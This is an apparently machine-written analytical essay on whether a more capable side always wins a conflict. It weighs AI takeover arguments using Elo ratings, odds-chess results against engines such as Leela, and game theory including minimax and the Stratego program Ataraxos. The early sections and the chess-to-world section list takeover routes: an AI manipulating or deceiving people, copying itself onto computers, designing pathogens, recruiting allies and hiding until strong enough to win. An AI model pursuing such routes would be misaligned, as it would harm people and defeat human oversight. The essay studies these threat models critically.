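# Does the smarter side always win? Capability advantage in conflicts with hidden information and mixed motives

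## The claim that the smarter side must win

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence include the claim that if an AI system makes far better decisions than people do, and its aims clash with theirs, the system will win. Such a system would have a capability advantage, meaning that it is better than its opponents at making effective decisions. This is distinct from an advantage in material resources, such as money, weapons or numbers. A general with the better plan has a capability advantage even if the enemy has more tanks. People who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the side with the capability advantage to end up with the material resources as well.

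The claim that the smarter side must win is true of some contests and plainly wrong about others. Whether it holds depends largely on what each side starts with, what it can see, how much luck is involved, how many other parties are involved, and whether the two sides have anything to gain from a settlement.

### The argument as its defenders give it

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that a weak AI system that would benefit from controlling the world might just obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. It could succeed, the site says, because intelligence, broadly defined as any trait that goes into making effective decisions, confers a kind of power. As evidence, the site claims that humans, though physically weaker than chimpanzees, would still win if all the world's chimpanzees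 banded together against them, even with equal numbers on each side.

The next argument is an analogy with chess. An ordinary player facing Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster and former world champion, can predict losing but not the moves that will bring the loss. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as Carlsen. This is a valid answer to the objection that nobody has explained how an AI system would beat humanity, because not knowing how a defeat would happen is no evidence that it won't. But people are confident that Carlsen would win because he has a long public record of beating strong players at chess. No such record exists for a war between humanity and a machine, so confidence about its outcome needs a different basis.

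AISafety.info concedes that the chess argument matters only where the space of strategies is large and complex, with room for surprising ones, but argues that the real world is complex enough. An AI system could get rich without proving it was human, as the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin did. It could build psychological models of particular people and use them to persuade, deceive or frighten them. It could also break into computers and copy itself onto them, or design a pathogen and hire people to do the laboratory work. It could do several of these at once, along with things nobody has thought of. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, bases a related argument on the large number of AI copies that might run together.

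People outside AI safety also use the two comparisons. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, used both in an interview with BBC Science Focus, where he asked with a laugh whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

But a large space of strategies also contains defences, and the weaker side is searching it too. Complexity also doesn't always give the better thinker an advantage. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement because they are complex. For example, an AI system probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. The argument therefore works only if the world is complex in a way that skill can exploit.

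### Guaranteed, likely or near certain

Chess players have a precise way of talking about how much better one player is than another. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's own rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a player rated 400 points higher, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points and the weaker one about 9, from some mix of wins and draws. At a gap of 800 points the expected score is 0.99, and as the gap grows further it approaches 1 but never reaches it.

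A "superhuman" player is better than the best humans at a stated task over many attempts, but it does not necessarily win every time.

The formula helps separate three claims that people often confuse: that the more capable side is guaranteed to win, that it is likely to win, and that its victory becomes nearly certain once the gap is large enough. In chess, a 400-point favourite is likely to win but not guaranteed to, while an 1,800-point favourite is, for practical purposes, certain to win.

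Hardly anyone claims that the smarter side is guaranteed to win. A footnote in AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* says that the aim is only to show that AI systems "could defeat us if they so chose", and sets aside the case of several rival systems, which might hold each other in check or team up. The Carlsen and chimpanzee comparisons support a weaker claim, that a much more capable side is almost certain to win. If "sufficiently capable" just means "capable enough to win", then a sufficiently capable AI system wins by definition, and the claim is uninformative. To avoid this, a defender has to describe the capability gap independently of the result and give a reason to think that a gap of that size settles this kind of conflict.

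Elo ratings give no reason to think the smarter side must win. A rating gap summarises results in one particular game, and the formula turns that gap into expected scores. The formula does not specify how large a gap a given advantage in thinking produces, and this varies enormously from game to game. In tic-tac-toe, two competent players can each force a draw, so no gap can open between them even if one is far more intelligent. Adding dice to a game of skill makes the better player lose more often, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in rating. Most of the dispute is about whether a war, a market or a struggle for political control is more like chess or more like tic-tac-toe.

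The case for taking AI takeover seriously holds even if an AI's bid for control would probably fail. The risk is the chance that developers build a very capable system and it makes such a bid, multiplied by the chance that the bid succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 40 per cent. The total risk is then about 40 per cent if success is 99 per cent likely, 20 per cent if it is 50 per cent likely, and 4 per cent if it is 10 per cent likely. Any of these risks would justify a great deal of effort to prevent a loss that nobody could reverse.

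*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states its conclusion in its title, where "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. A conclusion this strong requires that the smarter side be nearly certain to win when the capability gap is large, and that the gap be large by the time the conflict comes.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, holds a less absolute view. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow development enough to lower it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh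 Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that there was perhaps one chance in three of superintelligence within the year if nobody slows down.

Each of these estimates is a product of several probabilities, so none of those probabilities can be lower than the estimate. A takeover requires a successful bid for control, sudden or gradual, so someone who puts takeover at even odds must give such a bid at least even odds of success. Christiano seems to put the odds of success much higher. He told Patel that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling systems much better than humans at almost everything. The uncertainty in the forecast therefore lies mostly in whether and when such systems arrive and what they try to do. Once such systems exist and are hostile, Christiano's view of how the conflict would go is fairly close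 to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### What it means to win

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum because every half-point one player gains is a half-point the other gives up. In a non-zero-sum or mixed-motive game, some outcomes are better for both sides than others. For example, two firms in a price war can both go bankrupt, and both can do well if it stops.

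The other basic distinction is between perfect and imperfect information. Under perfect information, every player can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess. Information is imperfect when a player does not know something relevant that another player knows or has done. Poker is the usual example, because each player holds cards the others cannot see.

Players are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each move at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, any strategy is equally likely to win, lose or tie each round, so a player's average gain is zero no matter how intelligent they are.

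The smarter side regains its advantage as soon as its opponent falls into a habit. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. This is exploitative play, which targets the mistakes a particular opponent is expected to make. It can be exploited in turn, because the opponent can notice the pattern and switch to scissors. Nobody can compute an equilibrium for a war, so people cannot rely on one for protection as they can in rock-paper-scissors. Still, the game is enough to refute the idea that superior thinking must always find an edge.

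In a two-player zero-sum game, the question of who won has one answer, but in other conflicts it may have several. A country can win a war and still end up poorer than if it had accepted its enemy's last offer. Grace similarly objects that writers on AI risk seem to treat "control" as zero-sum when it is not. AISafety.info's own account includes an intermediate stage at which AI systems and humans trade, which would make no sense if their interests were completely opposed.

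Defenders of the argument can answer by defining defeat precisely. Wells quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, under which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition is usable, but it is different from human extinction, which Christiano treats as a possible consequence of takeover rather than part of it. An AI system could meet the definition and leave most people alive. A conflict could also kill a great many people and leave no AI system in charge, in which case both sides would have lost.

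The chess and chimpanzee comparisons hide these complications because they hold nearly everything except capability fixed. In chess, the rules put the two players on equal terms. Both have the same pieces and see the whole board, their interests are exactly opposed, and neither can call in allies or unplug the other, so skill decides the outcome.

Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than intelligence, and nearly all the other differences favour humans. Modern people have language, weapons, states and a stock of knowledge that no individual could have produced. AISafety.info's comparison gives the two species equal numbers but leaves these advantages in place. A contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that a human child raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence over the world, despite having the same human brain. An AI system in conflict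 with humanity would be in a different position from both modern people and that child. It might know most of what humans have written down, but it would begin in a world where humans own the buildings, the power stations and the army.

### The objection that intelligence is not power

Grace, who has developed this criticism at length, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average 21st-century American. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's wealth came from intelligence, but mostly that of other people, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Large projects also depend on many people's work. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, working on it. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person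 to match what a whole society does.

Grace also uses everyday examples. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls well short of dominance. One could reply that humans are too alike in ability for comparisons among them to reveal much. Grace responds that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected one point in a hundred thousand games. This shows that humans vary widely in one narrow skill. It is harder to say whether they differ as much in the general ability to make effective decisions, so the objection still has some force.

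Humans facing an AI system will have AI tools of their own. The fair comparison, as Grace says, is with people who have the best AI tools of the day, and the system's advantage over them may be much smaller than its advantage over unaided humans.

These points mainly count against a quick victory when the capability gap is moderate. Grace's essay uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it allows that AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb humanity's knowledge and to coordinate. Grace shares the worry about large gaps: AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over the world, whereas systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not. Overall, Grace concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern but that there is no good case for thinking disaster overwhelmingly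 likely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that the concept conflates capability with power, and that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. Narayanan discussed the same theme in October 2026 on an episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

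More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative, but hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They reject the view that a superintelligence would simply remove these bottlenecks.

This argument is persuasive about hospitals and law firms, where committees slow the adoption of new tools. It is less clearly an answer to Christiano, because a system seeking control could influence the people inside institutions without waiting for the institutions to reform. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's suggestion that an AI system could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals off against each other, and leave the public unsure whether the culprit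 was the AI, a technology company or the government. The two camps disagree about whether taking power requires the cooperation of many people and, if it does, how hard that cooperation is to get.

People may also hand power to AI systems before any conflict begins. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force. He argues against a scenario from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which companies pass more and more work to AI agents until the agents control the development of future systems, and governments and armies may depend on them entirely. However likely this scenario is, the AI systems in it already hold much of the force by the time of the conflict, so it doesn't show pure intellect beating superior force. It also weakens one of Grace's points from 2022, that AI systems would lack money, rights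 and positions of trust, because that handicap matters less as people delegate more work to them.

These disagreements rest on a question Grace poses: if Charlotte is more intelligent than David but he has more of everything else, will she later have the larger share of control? Grace knew of no reason to think so in general. Historical cases are poor tests because people who differ in ability also differ in many other ways, and because materially stronger sides have lost wars for other reasons. A stronger chess player who gives up a knight or queen before the first move is much closer to Charlotte's position.

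## How large a material handicap better play can overcome

In chess, a stronger player can give odds by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Odds games are the cleanest available measure of skill against resources, because they involve no hidden information or chance, and each side's material can be counted. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. Each side normally starts with 39 points, excluding the king, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

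### Positions that skill cannot save

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, starts with an extreme hypothetical: a chess game against a machine that is a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem but has only its king and pawns. Hoel, who is out of practice at chess, expects that he would win easily by trading piece for piece. The machine would lose because no winning plan exists from that position.

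Hoel's next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. He argues that a change in starting resources could leave the machine unable to beat even a mediocre player, and that delaying its start by 30 seconds would probably let great human players win consistently. The machine may think a hundred times faster, but the game doesn't run any faster for it. A lone superintelligence trying to conquer the world would be even worse off, like a StarCraft player with one worker on a map already covered in enemy bases.

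Hoel is right about the king and pawns, and the example shows that some positions are lost however clever the player is. It doesn't tell us whether a player missing 3 or 9 points of material, rather than 31, would also be lost. The StarCraft claims are guesses. Hoel reports no games with a delayed start or altered resources, though some would be easy to play.

### An amateur against Stockfish

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal played against the chess engine Stockfish 14 to find out how large a material handicap better play can overcome. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, while the best human players are in the 2800s. titotal put their own rating at about 1100, which is casual-player level. With equal material, the Elo formula gives a player at that level about one win in 1.3 million games against Stockfish.

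Against Stockfish without its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost one of ten overall. With Stockfish missing both bishops, titotal lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth. With Stockfish missing one rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to get a win, for a win rate of roughly 2 per cent. With Stockfish missing only a knight, titotal had no realistic chance of winning.

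The winning method was simply to avoid terrible mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, or 30 per cent more. Trading all the knights and bishops makes the count 27 to 18, or 50 per cent more, and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

The rook result seems odd because a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal attributes it to the rook sitting in the corner and doing little until late in the game. The amateur was effectively playing Stockfish on level terms during the opening, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook could join in. Resources are worth much less than their nominal value when their owner cannot use them yet.

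titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, given an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might have a huge advantage in intelligence and they might have a huge advantage in resources. At some level of imbalance the task becomes too hard for any intelligence, so a less intelligent AI under human control, with more resources behind it, might defeat a smarter one that had escaped. titotal didn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a war, except that it would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles against much worse numbers.

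A reader pointed out that many strategy games give their computer opponents extra resources at the hardest settings, and that people reliably beat them anyway. This is also some evidence against Hoel's view of StarCraft, although those opponents are often crude.

Titotal suggested in passing that a human grandmaster might be better than Stockfish at playing with a material handicap, because a grandmaster could set traps that a particular opponent was likely to fall for. Within about a year, engines were doing something similar.

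### Engines built to play from behind

A normal chess engine plays lost positions badly because its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the moves that have looked best so far for both sides. The deeper it searches, the more fully it works out the best reply to each of its own traps, and the more its evaluation assumes that the opponent will play that reply.

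Suppose an engine that is a queen down has two moves. A quiet move gives it a 5 per cent chance of winning whatever the opponent does. A trap gives it an 80 per cent chance if the opponent misses the one good reply, and no chance otherwise. A search that assumes perfect replies will choose the quiet move, even though the trap would win 40 per cent of games against a person who finds the good reply half the time.

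*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed this assumption. On its own turns, the engine searches as usual. On the opponent's turns, it searches as usual for a set number of visits, then keeps sampling replies in the same proportions as it has so far, however bad some of them turn out to be. The engine can therefore look further ahead while still assuming that the opponent makes mistakes.

Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The ordinary search won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions a move and 35 per cent at 800, but increasing the number to 20,000 lowered its win rate to 25 per cent. The new version won 37, 58 and 82 per cent at the same three settings. It also raised the Leela odds programs' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points.

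The other large improvement was in the neural network that evaluates positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the project first used its standard networks for odds games, and that they sometimes played as though their missing bishops were still on the board. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, helped produce replacements. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he says each was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. His colleague Kolby McGowan explained in the same discussion that in these games a Leela network plays a piece down, always with the same colour, against a network that imitates human play. The new network learns from them how to play at a disadvantage and how people tend to respond, so the search can look for moves people are likely to miss.

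The resulting style is strange. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this makes its position objectively worse, and steering into pawn formations that few people have ever played. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish such moves. This is exploitative play, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, but aimed at human players in general.

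Some of the tricks are just good technique for the side that is behind. When a forum user suggested that the tricks would fail against other engines, Kaufman (2025) replied in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. The side that is behind should therefore avoid trades, for the same reason that titotal's strategy was to trade pieces when ahead.

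Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because small disturbances grow and prediction gets harder. But in odds chess, Leela does best when it can keep the position complicated. Chess has no random disturbances, though, so this example shows only that complexity by itself doesn't favour the side with more material.

### What the new engines have achieved

In 2024, the first specialised network played an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It started each of the 18 games without one of its knights and won 14. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best earlier result for an engine under these conditions was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

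Grandmasters could still compete with Leela at slower speeds. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin narrowly won an eight-game match at knight odds. He had 60 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that he won the first two games and lost one, and that Leela drew the last game from a losing endgame.

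Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess, faced a stronger version that May, after the project had adopted Joshi's search. They played blitz, with Nakamura getting 3 minutes a game plus 2 seconds a move. He lost the match at knight odds, winning only the first of 16 games. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Nakamura later lost a match at rook odds, where the larger handicap helped him less than he had expected. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet, which is faster than blitz.

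The best evidence on slow games comes from a club event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, and the organisers could rule out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games at rook odds against players rated from 1900 to 2463, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Its performance rating (the rating at which the Elo formula would predict its score) was 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. This figure may be too low, because most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably better than their ratings.

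In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. After 300 games against strong players Leela was scoring over 86 per cent, so he allowed an extra second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best player at that speed, Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Kaufman then opened a new challenge with Leela missing both knights, and predicted that it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

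The table gives Leela's effective win rate in these contests, which counts a draw as half a win.

| Opponent | Handicap | Human's time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Effective win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
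| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Jerusalem players, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

The Jerusalem result and the top-50 result look alike, but the grandmasters' average rating was 2714 and the Jerusalem players' was 2166.

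These results overturn part of titotal's findings. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated its queen-odds program's strength at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating for 15-minute-style games was 1600. If the project was using the Lichess scale, then even at 2000, titotal would be expected to score about 9 points in a hundred games under the Elo formula, compared with about 90 against Stockfish.

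Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Lichess games, suggests that people who start winning get bored and move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay at the same one. People also copy Leela's quick pace and so play worse than usual. These effects matter less in prize games, although most of those were blitz.

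In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing, because people playing that fast make blunders they would never make with more time. Kaufman agreed that Leela would perform several hundred rating points worse in slow games. But he replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, cheating is harder to detect in long games, and a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour.

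### What a piece or a minute is worth

Leela Chess Zero estimates that each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points in odds games and the first move about 100. On its scale, a rook is worth 1.6 points more than a knight, so giving rook odds instead of knight odds should lower Leela's performance by about 110 Elo points. Nakamura's two scores imply a difference of about 210. Some of the extra difference probably comes from his having the first move in eight of the fourteen rook games, and the rest could easily be luck.

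Thinking time is worth much more. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, and the project concludes that slow play is worth about 600 points to the human. At 70 points per point of material, that is roughly the value of a queen. Over a 60-move game, each player gets 5 minutes at the blitz setting and two hours at the Jerusalem one, 24 times as long, or between four and five doublings. Each doubling of the human's time is therefore worth about 130 Elo points, or nearly two pawns. This is only a rough estimate, since the human players in the two samples were very different.

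The number of rating points a piece is worth also depends on the strength of the players. The project estimates that in slow games Leela would break even with a 2600-rated player at knight odds and with a 2400-rated player at rook odds. Engines on level terms are rated around 3500, so giving up a knight is equivalent to losing roughly 900 points, and giving up a rook instead adds only 200 more. (Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the 900-point figure is approximate.) In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman describes a similar pattern among human players. He estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title just below grandmaster, about 600 when that player is rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players often lose a piece by accident, so starting with an extra one has less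 effect on the result. titotal's father could give a child queen odds and still win many of the games, while Stockfish at the same odds lost to the adult.

So a material advantage helps most when the side that has it already knows how to use it, which can take a lot of skill. In the Jerusalem games, everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook scored at least 97 per cent on a measure of how closely their moves matched an engine's choices, and some people who scored over 90 per cent still lost. Yet all of them started from positions that a player should win with correct play. Better play by the engine gives the human more chances to make mistakes, but Graham Laight, a participant in the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge, observed that an engine so far behind cannot win or even draw unless the human blunders.

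Even a beginner can beat Leela if the handicap is large enough. A commenter on the Lichess data, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, played Leela when it had no bishops or knights. After nine attempts and one stalemate, the commenter won in about 40 minutes by defending every piece and trading at each opportunity. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, it had so few moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. Hoel's claim that some positions are beyond saving still holds despite Leela's progress, but the handicap needed to create such a position has grown a great deal.

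### From the chessboard to the world

Stockfish was already far better than any human at ordinary chess when an amateur beat it nine times in ten with a material handicap. Later gains in handicap play came mainly from a better model of human mistakes, and hardly at all from better ordinary chess. How well an AI system does on equal terms is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with far fewer resources than its opponent. Estimates of how large a human advantage would be safe are also a poor guide; titotal's was reasonable in 2023 but badly out of date two years later.

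The chess evidence is probably too favourable to humans in one respect, because the human players could practise. titotal lost dozens of games at rook odds before winning one, and Xiong had to recover from a losing first day. People trying to stop a hostile AI system might get only one attempt. The system might also get only one, whereas Leela's networks had hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans. The system would need to learn how people respond from some other source, and it is uncertain whether it could do this well.

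Pace would matter too, if the chess results carry over to real conflicts. In a conflict that unfolds over minutes, such as an attack on computer networks, people would have little time to think, like blitz players. In one that takes months, they could consult each other, use their own AI tools and correct some of their mistakes.

The biggest difference is that material in chess can hardly grow. Players get no new pieces, except when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes a queen, and pieces never change sides. titotal acknowledged that technological progress, defections and betrayal all favour the more intelligent party. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which gives an idea of how much defection could matter. Each piece that changes sides closes the gap by twice its value, so a side that is 9 points behind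 can draw level by winning over 4.5 points' worth. An AI system that could recruit people or take over machines would gain in the same way, and one that invented a better weapon might make the original count irrelevant.

But the better thinker doesn't get these benefits automatically. Inventions usually need laboratories and factories, and the side with more material has more of both. It can also offer defectors more. The starting imbalance could also be far larger than a queen. An AI system that people caught early might face every army in the world while still running on computers and electricity that people control. titotal points out that intelligence doesn't help much against a missile flying at a server farm at 800 kilometres an hour.

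Another of titotal's readers objected to the words "caught early", because a hostile AI system would have every reason to hide until it was strong enough to win. People who didn't know a conflict had begun would not use their advantage. In odds chess, both players know when the game starts and can see which pieces are missing.

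## Hidden information and chance in two-player contests

An amateur with an extra queen can beat a chess engine partly because both players can see the whole board. Armies, companies and spies hide their resources and plans from each other. Secrecy changes how a good player should play and limits how much a better player can gain.

### Why good play has to be random

Matching pennies is about the simplest game with hidden information. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them together. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. Each round, one player gains a penny and the other loses one.

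Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even's average gain per round is then:

from showing heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

from showing tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If q is above one half, Even profits by always showing heads, and if it is below one half, by always showing tails. Even gains nothing either way only when q is exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to Even's own mix of heads and tails, so both players should in effect toss their coins.

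While the best move in a chess position is still the best if the opponent knows it is coming, any fixed choice in matching pennies loses every time once the opponent has worked it out. An army that has to defend two mountain passes with enough troops for only one has the same problem. If it always guards the northern pass, the enemy will come through the southern one. An alternative is a plan that assigns a probability to each choice, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

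The right probabilities are often unequal. Suppose Even now gains three pennies when both coins show heads, with the other results unchanged. Odd should then show heads only a third of the time. Even should do the same, though this is less obvious. With these strategies, Even gains an average of a third of a penny per round from Odd. Odd can't reduce this loss by thinking harder, because it comes from the rules.

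### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value, v, that works like that third of a penny. Let x be the first player's mixed strategy, y the second player's, and G(x, y) the first player's average gain. Then:

max over x of min over y of G(x, y) = min over y of max over x of G(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, moving second gives no advantage when both players can randomise. The first player has a strategy that secures an average of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player's average to at most v.

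A player who follows a minimax strategy could publish it, keeping only the coin tosses secret, and a vastly more intelligent opponent would gain nothing from reading it. In any game that treats both sides alike, such as rock-paper-scissors, the strategy guarantees at least an even score on average, so a person using it would do at least as well as a superintelligent opponent.

The strategy doesn't have to be perfect either. Someone who shows heads 55 per cent of the time in ordinary matching pennies loses at most a tenth of a penny per round on average, because even an opponent who knows this wins only 55 per cent of rounds.

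However, the theorem guarantees only an average result, so a minimax player can still lose any particular round. It also guarantees only what the starting position is worth, so it helps little if that position is hopeless. And it applies only to two players with exactly opposed interests, so it offers no such protection in six-player poker, for example.

The usual reply is that people can't compute minimax strategies for large games. Two-player Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board wargame in which the players hide the identities of their pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The right frequency for each choice also depends on the frequencies of all the others. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) quotes a researcher as saying, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", which makes each bluff worth less.

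Players also have to reason about what the other side knows. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, show two seemingly unrelated positions from this game, each after two moves a side, that are connected by a chain of nine steps of "I think that you think". A player who tried to reason fully about one would therefore have to consider the other. Later in a game, a player often cannot tell which of a million positions is the real one.

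So the reply is correct about unaided people, because the theorem proves that a safe strategy exists without providing a practical way to find it. But computers can now find good approximations of such a strategy in some very large games.

### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag or by leaving the enemy with no legal moves.

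Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos, a Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. One neural network arranged the pieces and another chose the moves. Training increased the probability of the choices that led to wins.

When information is hidden, simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. The team prevented this by adding a penalty that pulled the networks towards random play. The penalty and the size of each update both started large and shrank during training. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

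The team next trained a belief network to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The network learned from games the finished program played against itself, where the computer could check each guess against a record of every piece. Given what a player can see, it generates complete arrangements of the opponent's pieces, producing the likelier ones more often.

Ataraxos uses both kinds of network during a game. Before each move, it samples possible enemy arrangements. For each move it might make, it plays the game forward from those arrangements, using its move network to choose for both sides, and estimates its chances of winning from the positions it reaches. In matches, it played 1,000 of these continuations in about 1.3 seconds, each 40 moves long counting both sides' moves. It then increases the probability of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the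 adjusted probabilities.

The search has to keep its adjustments to the move network's choices modest. In the team's tests, the move network alone had an Elo rating of 2095 (on a scale specific to those tests), and adding the search raised it to 2218. Removing the term that keeps the search close to the trained network's choices lowered the rating to 1733. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so relying too heavily on that assumption produces moves that work only against Ataraxos. The belief network mattered less. Replacing it with guesses that assumed the opponent had played at random lowered the rating by about 70 points.

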